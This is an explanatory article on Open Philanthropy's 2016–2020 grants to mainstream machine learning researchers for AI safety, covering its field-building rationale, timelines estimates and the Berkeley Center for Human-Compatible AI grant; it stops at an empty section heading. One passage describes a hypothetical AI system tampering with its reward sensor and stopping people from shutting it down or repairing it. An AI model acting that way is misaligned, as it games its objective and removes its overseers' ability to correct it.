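# Why Open Philanthropy funded mainstream machine learning researchers to work on AI safety, 2016–2020

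## Open Philanthropy and AI safety research in 2016

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking foundation. Between 2016 and 2020 it paid academics in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which systems learn from data, to work with their students on problems it thought relevant to catastrophic risks from future AI. It also funded criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. The foundation was first called the Open Philanthropy Project, and on 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving but kept its mission (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

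### The foundation and its money

Most of Open Philanthropy's funding came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy advised them on their giving. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them, and in 2011 it announced GiveWell Labs, a side project for ideas that could not meet that standard. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy. GiveWell (2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June 2017, so it was still formally part of GiveWell when it made its first AI grants.

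In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) expected the foundation to finish investigating more than $100 million in grants in 2016, up from under $20 million the year before. That was still well below the yearly budget, which he put at 5% of the available capital. The foundation had enough money, but its staff of twenty-odd was too small to find good uses for it. When it made AI a priority for 2016, it was mainly committing senior staff's time.

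Karnofsky, the executive director, explained in a June 2017 talk how Open Philanthropy chose its grants (transcript in GiveWell, 2017). A programme officer led the strategy in each cause and proposed grants, which Karnofsky and Tuna questioned before giving final approval. About half of an officer's spending was to go to grants that persuaded the two of them outright, and another 40% to grants whose case they could imagine accepting if they knew more. The last 10% could go to grants that made no sense to them. Karnofsky described himself and Tuna as non-experts, and the rule let officers act on judgements that non-experts could not follow.

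### Choosing causes and accepting failure

The foundation compared causes on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, since an extra dollar should achieve more where there is less funding. Tractability is the extent to which philanthropic funding can contribute to progress.

Open Philanthropy also had an unusual attitude to risk. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the foundation was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the good that each possible outcome would do, multiplied by its probability and added up. In Open Philanthropy's example, one grant of $1 million will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while another of the same size has a 90% chance of achieving nothing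 and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The foundation would rate the two as equally promising, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, but a cautious donor would choose the first. Karnofsky suspected that the best philanthropy resembled venture capital, with a few enormous successes making up for many failures. As an example of such a success, he pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's early support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution.

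Karnofsky said that a funder who gives this way cannot wait for strong evidence or for experts to agree. He also refused to promise that the foundation could fully justify its grants in writing. Staff argued for a grant in an internal document, and after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, other staff adapted the document for publication. The published grant pages are therefore an incomplete record of the foundation's reasons.

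### The people

Open Philanthropy planned for Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, to work on the subject full-time in 2016, with Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead. Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Future of Life Institute in Boston, two small organisations concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Beckstead, also a programme officer, held a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers and had been a research fellow at the Oxford institute, according to 80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017).

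The foundation relied on four young machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, for technical judgement. Amodei was a research scientist at the Silicon Valley AI lab of the Chinese company Baidu in 2015 and had moved to OpenAI, then a non-profit AI research company, by March 2017. Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) recorded a conversation with him, and he had also joined OpenAI by early 2017.

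Karnofsky called his advisers Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt close friends. He had met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations about the AI work, but he thought a rule against taking advice from friends would be worse, because it would have shut out some of the people whose opinions he valued most.

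### What the foundation feared

The central term in its thinking was transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which any one of the following would satisfy:

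- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to cause such a transition.
- AI that could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

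He wanted a broader category than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence." It might include a system that transformed a few sciences but could do little else.

In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out the case for making AI a priority. He expected progress in AI to be good for the world overall, and he thought the AI systems of the time posed none of the dangers that concerned him. The two main dangers were misuse risk, that people would deliberately use a very powerful technology to cause harm, as a dictator or terrorist might, and accident risk, that a powerful AI system would do serious harm that nobody intended. He gave less attention to unemployment and inequality from automation, which he expected to arrive more gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

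His example of an accident involved reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it the most "reward", a number it receives from its environment. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had built a system that played Atari video games very well, using the score as its reward. A far more capable system acting in the real world could tamper with its own reward sensor so that it always reports the maximum, and then stop anyone from shutting the system down or repairing it. This would solve the mathematical problem the designers posed, but not in the way they wanted. Testing might not expose the fault, because a system might discover the trick only after it had become sophisticated and seen a lot of real-world data.

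AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems robustly try to do what their designers intend, even when the systems are far more capable than the designers. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) used "misalignment risks" to mean situations where people exert most of their influence over the world through AI systems but cannot get those systems to reliably pursue their operators' objectives. He included both systems that misunderstand what people want and systems that behave erratically in circumstances nobody anticipated.

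Karnofsky's rough impression was that the overall probability of a catastrophic accident was not high, given that people would take precautions, but he reported that the people he had asked disagreed very widely. Because the stakes were enormous, the argument required only a modest probability, and hits-based giving favours arguments of this kind.

### The estimate of 10% in 20 years

How soon transformative AI might arrive affected how urgent this work was. In May 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. He was moderately confident in that estimate, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. The following year Dewey restated the estimate as a greater than 10% chance by 2036, so that the deadline would not move later each time someone repeated it.

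Karnofsky drew on several kinds of evidence for the number and trusted some more than others. In the survey he found most useful, leading AI researchers estimated the year by which there was a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most of them had answered without much thought. He learned little from projections of computing power about what AI would be able to do with it. He put more weight on a list of the kinds of reasoning that humans could do and AI could not, which Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were drafting with three other early-career researchers. The list was not clearly long, many of its items seemed like they might share solutions, and none obviously required decades of trial and error. The six researchers' own guesses, taken together, suggested a probability of 10% or more.

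So the estimate depended heavily on the private judgement of a few people, half of them Karnofsky's friends, and he conceded that outsiders had no good way to check it. He did name findings that would have lowered the figure, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems or more pessimistic guesses from the advisers. He also wrote that AI would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority, if the chance of transformative AI in 20 years had been negligible. The 20-year window mattered because philanthropy tends to produce results slowly, and a technology that might be 20 years off is already urgent if a funder needs decades to help a body of research mature.

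### Two groups with little overlap

Karnofsky saw two groups relevant to these risks. The first was the field of AI and machine learning research, which was large, growing and well funded in both academia and industry, but devoted very little of its effort to the dangers of far more advanced systems. He thought its culture and institutions gave researchers little incentive to study them. The second was a few small organisations that existed to reduce such risks, most of them with ties to effective altruism. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary investigation by Open Philanthropy from 2015, reported that the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million a year, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason, took in about $1.2 million in 2014. Few of the people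 in these organisations had substantial experience of mainstream AI research.

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran a grant round for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Most of the money came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The round funded 37 projects. Dewey helped administer it and Amodei sat on the panel that reviewed the proposals, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017).

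Karnofsky still judged the cause highly neglected in 2016, because Musk was by then concentrating on OpenAI and the foundation knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. His biggest doubt had long been tractability. He used to think that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would almost certainly prove irrelevant. The chance that transformative AI would come fairly soon weakened this objection, as did conversations that convinced him there were already concrete problems to work on. He also thought that helping a field grow could be valuable even if its first results were not.

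### From sceptic to advocate

Karnofsky had known about the gap between the two groups for years, and had once drawn the opposite conclusion from it. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how his view changed. He met the idea of catastrophic risk from AI in 2007, through people around MIRI, and found it interesting but unproven. He gave the most weight to the fact that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it, and assumed that the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI that included his guess at the main counterargument, which was that advanced AI might work as a "tool" that gives people information and leaves the decisions to them, while MIRI seemed to assume an "agent" that acts on its own.

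Karnofsky began to doubt his guess after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he got to know more people who worked in AI. He heard that their colleagues mostly had no interest in AI safety, or avoided it for fear of looking unserious. They did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how AI more capable than humans could escape human control. It drew wide and often favourable attention, though Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that the alignment problem was real. No AI researcher that Karnofsky came across used his tool argument against the book. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that his guess had been wrong.

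By September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) described himself in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* as an advocate of work he had once been sceptical of funding. He now believed that no academic field counted as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks from AI, and that experts had been silent because studying those risks was nobody's job.

Open Philanthropy's conversations with outside researchers partly supported the view that the field had no good counterarguments to concerns about AI risk. In the spring of 2016 it asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers outside its circle to talk, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and 25 accepted. Most had not spent much time on the question, and most seemed broadly supportive of the foundation's aims. But a few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of strong scepticism declined, so the sample was probably friendlier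 than the field. The lack of good counterarguments removed Karnofsky's main reason for discounting the arguments he had first heard in 2007, but it did not show that the danger was real. Those arguments still had to be judged on their merits, with fewer outside experts to test them.

His new view was not an obvious reason to fund university researchers either. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, who worked outside mainstream machine learning. Why did the foundation decide to fund established machine learning professors and their students, most of whom had barely considered the subject? Did the programme prefer research on robustness (performance that holds up on unfamiliar or hostile inputs) to research on alignment, as people often say?

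## The argument for building a research field first

Karnofsky and Dewey were concerned first with people rather than any particular piece of research. They wanted many more capable researchers to be thinking about the risks by the time transformative AI arrived, and they saw research grants as a way to get them. In a New York talk that GiveWell (2017) transcribed, Karnofsky called field-building "the real intervention" that excited him in AI safety. Field-building is funding meant to increase the number and quality of people working on a subject, and the connections between them, beyond the results of any one project.

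Neither man set the argument out formally. Pieced together from their posts and talks, it has five premises:

1. Transformative AI might arrive within 20 years and could cause a catastrophe by accident. Karnofsky argued for this in May 2016.
2. Nobody can be certain when it will arrive, what form it will take or what will go wrong. Karnofsky therefore preferred to support work that would help in many scenarios.
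3. Things will probably go better if skilled people have already spent years on the risks when the technology arrives. Dewey made this the centre of his 2017 talk.
4. Such a group will not form soon enough by itself. Besides the lack of incentives within machine learning, Karnofsky pointed out that senior researchers rarely switch topics, while junior ones avoid a topic that has no senior people.
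5. Philanthropists can speed up the process, because they can support a field steadily for a long time without demanding early results. Karnofsky counted this among the things philanthropy does best.

The conclusion is that paying for research now can be worthwhile even if nobody ever uses the results.

### Dewey's two worlds

Dewey defended the third premise by comparing two imaginary worlds. In one, transformative AI comes somewhat by surprise, perhaps early, and few people have spent much of their careers on the problems it raises. In the other, professionals, including some of the best people in machine learning and policy, have worked on those problems full-time for years and criticised each other's work. He thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second world. Karnofsky similarly argued that, whatever form AI takes, we would be better off if 100 great people had already been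 thinking about its safety for ten years.

This is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates what a grant can achieve. In a world with a mature field, the technology probably also took longer to arrive, or more people took the danger seriously to begin with. Some of that world's better prospects would come from those differences, which funding the field would not change.

Dewey wanted to build two fields, one for technical research on AI safety and one to work out what governments and companies should do as AI advanced. He admitted that the foundation did not know how to build the second, because no academic discipline already had people with the right mix of knowledge. The technical field looked easier because academic machine learning already had people with the necessary skills, so funding could have a direct effect.

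### What early research could be worth

Karnofsky saw several ways technical work done in 2016 could be useful. A solution might directly reduce accident risk from transformative AI, or lead to a technique that would. The work might also clarify which properties are equally desirable in present-day and later systems. It could also build up the community of people who would eventually have to deal with the risks. Karnofsky thought such a community would be difficult to build without concrete technical problems to work on, so even a funder who cares only about building the community has to pay for research.

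A simple formula separates the value of the research from the value of the people. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not something the foundation used. Let V be the expected value of paying for one researcher's early work:

V = rD + qC

Here r is the probability that the research proves relevant to transformative AI, D is its value if it does, q is the probability that the researcher is still working on the risks when it matters, and C is the value of what that person then contributes. Suppose D is 100, C is 20, and the same money would do 5 units of good elsewhere.

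| r | q | rD | qC | V | Better than 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 11 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 1 | 6 | 7 | Yes |

If the research has a 10% chance of being relevant, the grant is worthwhile even if almost everyone later leaves the subject. If the chance is 1%, the grant is worthwhile only when q is above 20%, since (5 − 1)/20 = 0.2. So a funder can justify supporting research that will probably prove irrelevant, but only if it expects a good share of the researchers to stay.

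That condition is hard to meet over long periods. If 5% of researchers leave each year, about 36% remain after 20 years, which is enough in this example. At 10% a year, only about 12% remain, which is too few. A field can replace the people it loses by training new ones, which is a reason to build one instead of paying scattered individuals. In making their case, neither Karnofsky nor Dewey estimated how many researchers would stay.

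The quality of the research affects the second term too. Karnofsky expected the field to grow best if the people he supported were doing "good and plausibly useful work". Someone who spends five years on a badly chosen problem may also have less to contribute later.

The argument so far does not favour funding professors. In the essay Open Philanthropy published on his changed views, Karnofsky wrote that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is support people and communities that deeply share the philanthropist's goals, and he thought effective altruism was the most likely place to find them. Such people might well be more likely to stay with the subject than a professor who had several other interests. Funding professors therefore requires a further reason, such as their ability to bring other researchers into the field.

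### Too early, or too slow

The most obvious objection is that methods will change too much for early technical work to matter, which would make r in the formula close to zero. Karnofsky used to hold this view himself, and even in 2016 he thought it quite plausible that the technology was more than 100 years away.

He dropped it partly because transformative AI might come within 20 years. But early work becomes more relevant only in that scenario. If the scenario has a 10% chance of happening, and the work has a 30% chance of being relevant in it and no chance otherwise, r is still only 3%. His reason is stronger if a philanthropist's help also matters most when AI arrives early, since a later arrival would give other people time to do the work. Dewey reported in 2017 that the foundation increasingly believed it could make the biggest difference if timelines were short.

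Karnofsky's other reason, his conversations about concrete technical problems, applied however long transformative AI took. In June, Karnofsky's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) recommended a new paper of the same name by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, which outlined five technical problems related to accident risk. He thought the paper gave a good sense of how tractable the risks were. Four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of the foundation, so although the paper was good evidence that the advisers could state research problems clearly, it was weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought of those problems.

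Karnofsky kept part of his old view. At the June 2017 event in San Francisco that GiveWell transcribed, he said much of the value of safety research at that time came from building a community of people used to thinking about the subject. He called the value of ten years of pure safety research before any progress in AI capabilities "quite questionable", and expected the research to become more tractable as powerful AI came closer. Dewey had also found that much safety research requires fairly capable systems.

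Karnofsky's case depended heavily on expertise carrying over from one generation of methods to the next. Detailed knowledge of one algorithm is more likely to go out of date, but some expertise probably would carry over. For example, a researcher who has learned to look for ways a system could satisfy its formal goal while defeating its designers' purpose can do the same with a new kind of system.

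The opposite worry is that fields grow too slowly to help if transformative AI comes soon. Dewey thought field-building could obviously pay off over several decades, but he also considered it one of the best ways to prepare experts for short timelines, since the foundation could find PhD students who already had many of the necessary skills and get them working on the problems as soon as possible. This answer is reasonable if "short" means 10 or 20 years, as it did for Dewey, who asked whether each grant would be useful if artificial general intelligence came within about 20 years. Field-building would not help much if the timeline were two or three years, because new students would still be in graduate school.

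### The problem might be easy

One of Karnofsky's reservations was that catastrophic accidents might prove relatively easy to prevent, and that early work might look in hindsight like a poor use of resources. Dewey had met researchers who expected to solve alignment along the way because AI systems would not be useful without it. Others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to approach, and most were somewhere in between. Dewey replied that if the worst outcome was a new field and an easier problem than expected, "that seems pretty good".

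Building a field protects a funder against picking the wrong research topic, but not against picking an unnecessary cause. If AI safety is an easy problem, the research and the researchers are both worth less. The programme also used scarce senior staff time and years of talented researchers' working lives, as well as money.

Karnofsky's better answer was that early technical work might help settle the disagreement over how serious accident risks were. If it turned up highly promising ways to prevent accidents, people could turn their attention to misuse. This benefit could come early and does not depend on anyone staying in the field for 20 years. However, the argument supports some good exploratory research more strongly than it supports a large field.

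### Measuring the field instead of the risk

A funder trying to influence the long-run future cannot repeat the experiment to see which grants worked. Dewey's solution was to track the growth of the fields instead and learn which grants made them grow. He said it was "not a sure thing" that growth was the right goal, but it at least gave the foundation something to measure.

Karnofsky said in San Francisco that the foundation might count the people working on safety, count them again two years later, and ask its technical advisers how good the people and their research were. Staff could also forecast how many good papers would appear. He acknowledged that this involved a lot of subjectivity.

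However, the count can rise even if the risk does not fall. Researchers might relabel work they would have done anyway, or take a grant and then return to their old subject. The advisers were supposed to catch such cases, but they had also helped to define which problems mattered. If they had chosen the wrong problems, good work on those problems would still have looked to them like success. Even a perfect measure of growth could show only whether grants build fields, not whether a bigger field makes a catastrophe less likely, which is the premise that Dewey's two worlds were meant to support.

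Karnofsky would once have considered this a very serious defect. In 2007 he believed that people arrive at effective ideas mainly by trying something, seeing how it goes, adjusting it and trying again many times. He still valued such feedback in 2016 but no longer thought it was always necessary, partly because of what he had learned about the history of philanthropy.

### Precedents from philanthropy

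Early in his work on GiveWell Labs, Karnofsky reviewed 100 successes that foundations had claimed. In Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, he wrote that he had found few cases, if any, where a clever strategy within a sector seemed crucial. He suspected that a funder's most important choice is which sector to work in. The number and size of the successes surprised him, and many had involved less feedback than he expected. He doubted that they were the lucky few from an enormous number of attempts, because so many came from a handful of the largest foundations.

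One of his favourite examples was the contraceptive pill. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, paid for crucial early research that he thought the government would never have funded. The pill is an encouraging example of a risky grant, but researchers could test whether it prevented pregnancy, and nobody can run a comparable test on a method for controlling an AI system that does not exist yet.

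Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the foundation, looked for closer parallels in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He chose his cases partly because they resembled the small field of AI risk as the foundation saw it in mid-2016. His main finding was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods of growing a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked.

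Bioethics was the case Muehlhauser studied most carefully. From the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians began to study them full-time, with money from philanthropists and government. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded an institute that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When courts and government commissions took up the questions in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were the established experts, and they had a lasting influence on the law. Muehlhauser estimated that funders had probably played a major part in this for $10 million to $20 million.

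This is close to Dewey's second world, where experts are ready before the important decisions. It also shows why growth is an imperfect measure. Muehlhauser noted that people still debate whether the rise of bioethics was good, so a field may grow very successfully and still not do the good its funders hoped for.

The other cases were less encouraging as models:

- Free-market economists spent decades developing their ideas and were ready with an alternative when the economic crises of the 1970s came. But their policies benefited big businesses and rich people, who could pay to promote them. AI safety had no such natural backers.
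- The John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on the medicine of old age by 2012. The field grew much faster as a result, but some of the grants were disappointing, and Muehlhauser found it hard to judge how efficient the spending was.
- Funders of the American conservative legal movement accepted vague, distant goals and relied on their own judgement of people they knew well. They also commissioned a harsh review of the movement in 1980 and stopped funding much of what it criticised.

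The legal movement offers some support for Karnofsky's reliance on his advisers' judgement, but its funders succeeded partly because they were willing to admit that their earlier choices were wrong.

Muehlhauser warned that most of his case studies were quick and impressionistic. He also found many of his candidates in collections of philanthropic success stories, which cannot show how often attempts to build a field fail. Karnofsky told the San Francisco audience that successful funders had typically paid for everything that might work, and that the field then grew without anyone being able to tell exactly why. He concluded that the foundation might as well try, because there was "plenty of precedent".

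Muehlhauser published the case studies in April 2017, too late to have prompted the foundation's first grants. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky wrote that the foundation had recommended about $11 million in AI grants in 2016. He described AI as a cause with a very long time horizon and said the foundation could not yet point to any tangible impact.

The two failed fields Muehlhauser studied gave more specific guidance than the successful ones. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Neither field grew much over several decades. The simplest explanation is that neither idea may be feasible, but Muehlhauser suspected that the fields' advocates had also held them back, though he was very uncertain how much. The advocates sought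 popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the established scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists, cryobiologists and chemists, responded by keeping them out. For AI safety, the established scientists in the neighboring field were machine learning researchers, whom the foundation wanted to recruit.

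## Why established academics: acceptance within machine learning

Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that, ideally, leading researchers in AI and machine learning would play leading roles in thinking through the risks and the technical problems they raised. If Open Philanthropy had only wanted more people thinking about AI risk, it could have funded only the small organisations that already did so.

He wanted them partly for their competence. He thought AI researchers were the best people to judge which technical problems were tractable and whose work was impressive. The foundation would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round if non-technical staff had been choosing which proposals to fund.

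But he did not think that success in machine learning made someone a good judge of the danger. In the essay Open Philanthropy published on his changed views, he wrote that successful machine learning researchers had not necessarily had the time or inclination to reflect on long-term risks, and that good mental habits could not make up for this. He wanted these researchers' skills, and he wanted the rest of their field to take the subject seriously.

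### How a funder could turn the field against the subject

Karnofsky thought a well-meaning funder could easily do harm by promoting a line of research without enough input and "buy-in" from leading researchers, because people might then take all research on AI risk less seriously. He also thought publicity could do harm. Alarming media coverage could lead to premature regulation, and researchers who opposed the regulation might become hostile to any discussion of risk. He believed that efforts to publicize the risks had already contributed to inaccurate coverage.

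Hostility would matter because researchers review each other's papers and decide whom to hire. In a February 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours (2018), an organisation that gives career advice, Karnofsky argued that setting the media against scientists is a bad idea because they determine who gets tenure. A generous grant can support a student for five years, but the student still takes a large risk if hiring committees don't respect the subject.

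Karnofsky also said in the interview that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, Muehlhauser's two failed fields, had made certain topics "taboo and illegitimate" through hype, and that the foundation really did not want to repeat that mistake. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said another guest had warned that newcomers who declare one part of a field more important than the rest can alienate everyone else, who will expect to lose people and funding to it. Karnofsky thought that sounded possible but was wary of generalising.

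The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does not fit this theory well. The book attracted wide publicity without the dismissal Karnofsky had expected from AI researchers, and his friends in the field told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. Publicity had apparently helped, at least when it came with a careful argument. The case for quietly winning over researchers therefore rests on two fields that may have failed for other reasons, and on a plausible guess about how scientists react to being told their work is dangerous.

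### The conversations of spring 2016

Before it spent much money, the foundation tried to find out how researchers would react. It requested 35 conversations and held 25, in which staff explained their plans and asked for criticism. According to Karnofsky, about three-quarters of the 25 were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The others were with students and junior researchers at top departments and laboratories.

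The staff spoke to a couple of strong sceptics, fewer than they had expected. Karnofsky said the researchers' general support did not at all mean they would endorse everything in his post. The conversations made the foundation slightly more positive about its plans.

Updating only slightly was right. The conversations were often short, and because they were confidential, Karnofsky attributed no view to anyone, so outsiders cannot check his summary. Some likely sceptics had also declined to talk. If all ten of the missing researchers were strong sceptics, the total would rise from two of the 25 whom the staff met to 12 of 35, or about a third. That is a worst case, since some of the ten were probably just busy.

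The researchers also had a reason to be polite to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that practically everyone who advises a philanthropist may one day hope for money, and he repeated the joke that everybody laughs at a philanthropist's bad jokes. In 2016 the foundation was openly planning to fund technical research. It also found grantees through its outreach to machine learning researchers, including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, whose institute later received a grant (Open Philanthropy 2017).

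The conversations are fairly good evidence that the subject was not yet taboo, since about 19 senior people were willing to discuss it with a funder they barely knew. A year later, Dewey reported that it had been easier than expected to find common ground between what researchers could productively work on and what the foundation cared about.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to the University of California, Berkeley, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had publicly agreed that the alignment problem was real, would lead it. His collaborators were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths, all at Berkeley, along with two professors from Cornell and two from the University of Michigan.

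The Center's proposed topics mostly concerned value alignment. One method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from a person's behaviour what reward the person seems to be pursuing. The Center might apply this method to text and video as well as to behaviour observed directly.

People are inconsistent and can only think so far ahead, which makes their values hard to infer from what they do. A system built on the assumption that every move serves the player's goal would infer that a chess player who blundered wanted to lose. The Center therefore planned to study the structure of human values and how human limitations affect what a system can infer from behaviour. It might also work on objectives involving terms such as "health" and "death", which are not fully defined and only partly observable, and on trade-offs between different people's values.

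Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for thinking that the Center would help build the field:

- Researchers who were curious about AI safety would find it much easier to learn about and discuss the subject, and some might make a career of it.
- Researchers already working on AI safety might be able to give it more of their time and do better work.
- A well-funded center at a major university would, the foundation hoped, "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI.

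The foundation also had the impression, from Muehlhauser's unfinished research, that successful attempts to build a field very commonly included new academic centers.

Russell was a large part of the case. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about, and it considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Few people had both qualities, since most eminent professors were not focused on these risks and MIRI's staff, who were, lacked his standing in the field.

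The Center probably would not have opened when it did without Open Philanthropy's money. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources: $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of it was already committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for those grants was stiff and a decision was many months away. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait. It knew of no other funder likely to provide much soon, and it thought secure funding would help Russell recruit.

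Even so, the grant would cover only part of the Center's costs. Russell estimated that the Center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averages $1.1 million a year, which is more than half of his first-year estimate but only about a sixth of the eventual one.

### "Legitimacy" and what the foundation said

On the Berkeley grant page, Open Philanthropy wrote of "establishing AI safety research as a field". When it funded Bengio's institute the next year, it hoped that programmes of this kind could "provide leadership for the broader machine learning community". People may be tempted to say that the foundation was buying legitimacy, though neither the Berkeley page nor Karnofsky's May 2016 post uses that word. Karnofsky's remark about "taboo and illegitimate" topics comes closer, but he was describing what he wanted to avoid.

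Acceptance was clearly one of the aims, but it is harder to say whether it was the main one. Berkeley staff reviewed the grant page before publication, so Open Philanthropy was unlikely to write there that it was paying for a professor's reputation, even if that was its main reason. But the other two reasons for the Center, more researchers and better research, would justify a grant even if no outsider's opinion changed.

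In December 2017, at a San Francisco event that GiveWell (2018) transcribed, Karnofsky explained what acceptance might eventually achieve. Someone asked whether a company like Google could do so much work on AI capabilities that it outweighed the foundation's efforts. Karnofsky agreed that this was a valid worry and that a philanthropist often has little to offer such a company. But he said that an academic field could advise Google if it ever needed help with safety, and that more "quality academic work" would make it easier to persuade companies to hire their own safety teams.

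His example was Google DeepMind's safety team, which he thought existed partly because a few tiny non-profits had raised concerns. This shows that outsiders can influence a large company, but it is an odd example in favour of academic work, because the non-profits apparently influenced DeepMind without it.

### Can a famous grantee change colleagues' minds?

Suppose a respected professor accepts a grant and starts publishing on AI safety. Colleagues might think better of the subject because someone they admire has endorsed it, because they read the papers and see that there is real work to do, or because they notice that students who work on it can get jobs.

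Endorsements sometimes work. Russell's agreement helped change Karnofsky's mind about AI risk, but Russell had given it before the foundation paid him anything. When colleagues know that a foundation is paying a professor to study a subject, they learn less from his decision to study it, since he may have needed the money. Readers can judge a good paper for themselves, whoever paid for it. If grants to famous professors make a subject respectable, they probably do so mainly through the research and the students, while the professor's name mostly helps get people to look.

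Colleagues might also accept the research without accepting the reason for it. A machine learning researcher can find inverse reinforcement learning interesting and still consider talk of catastrophe absurd. That interest would be enough to produce technical papers, but not the better world Dewey described, in which experts have spent years thinking specifically about how transformative AI could affect the long-run future.

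Attitudes in the field changed, but the timing makes it hard to credit the grants. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes the subject as already becoming more mainstream in 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico conference, an open letter on AI and the founding of OpenAI. Karnofsky wrote in 2016, when the Berkeley grant was new, that he believed conventional wisdom among AI researchers had changed noticeably.

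Roughly a decade after the foundation began this work, Berger and Oehlsen wrote on its behalf, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, that expert concern had become more widespread and that Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had turned to AI safety. Russell had done so before the foundation funded him. Bengio's case fits the foundation's hopes better, since his institute received its grant in 2017, before he made that turn. By the time Berger and Oehlsen wrote, however, AI systems had also become far more capable and researchers had begun to observe misaligned behaviour in them, which could have worried the experts even without the foundation's funding.

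In a 2025 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving said it had seen many researchers switch into safety research over the last few years. If so, established researchers were more willing to change subjects than Karnofsky had assumed when he argued for building a field. A better test of the acceptance argument would be whether researchers the foundation had never funded were more likely to take up safety research if they worked near someone it had funded.

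### New work or a new label

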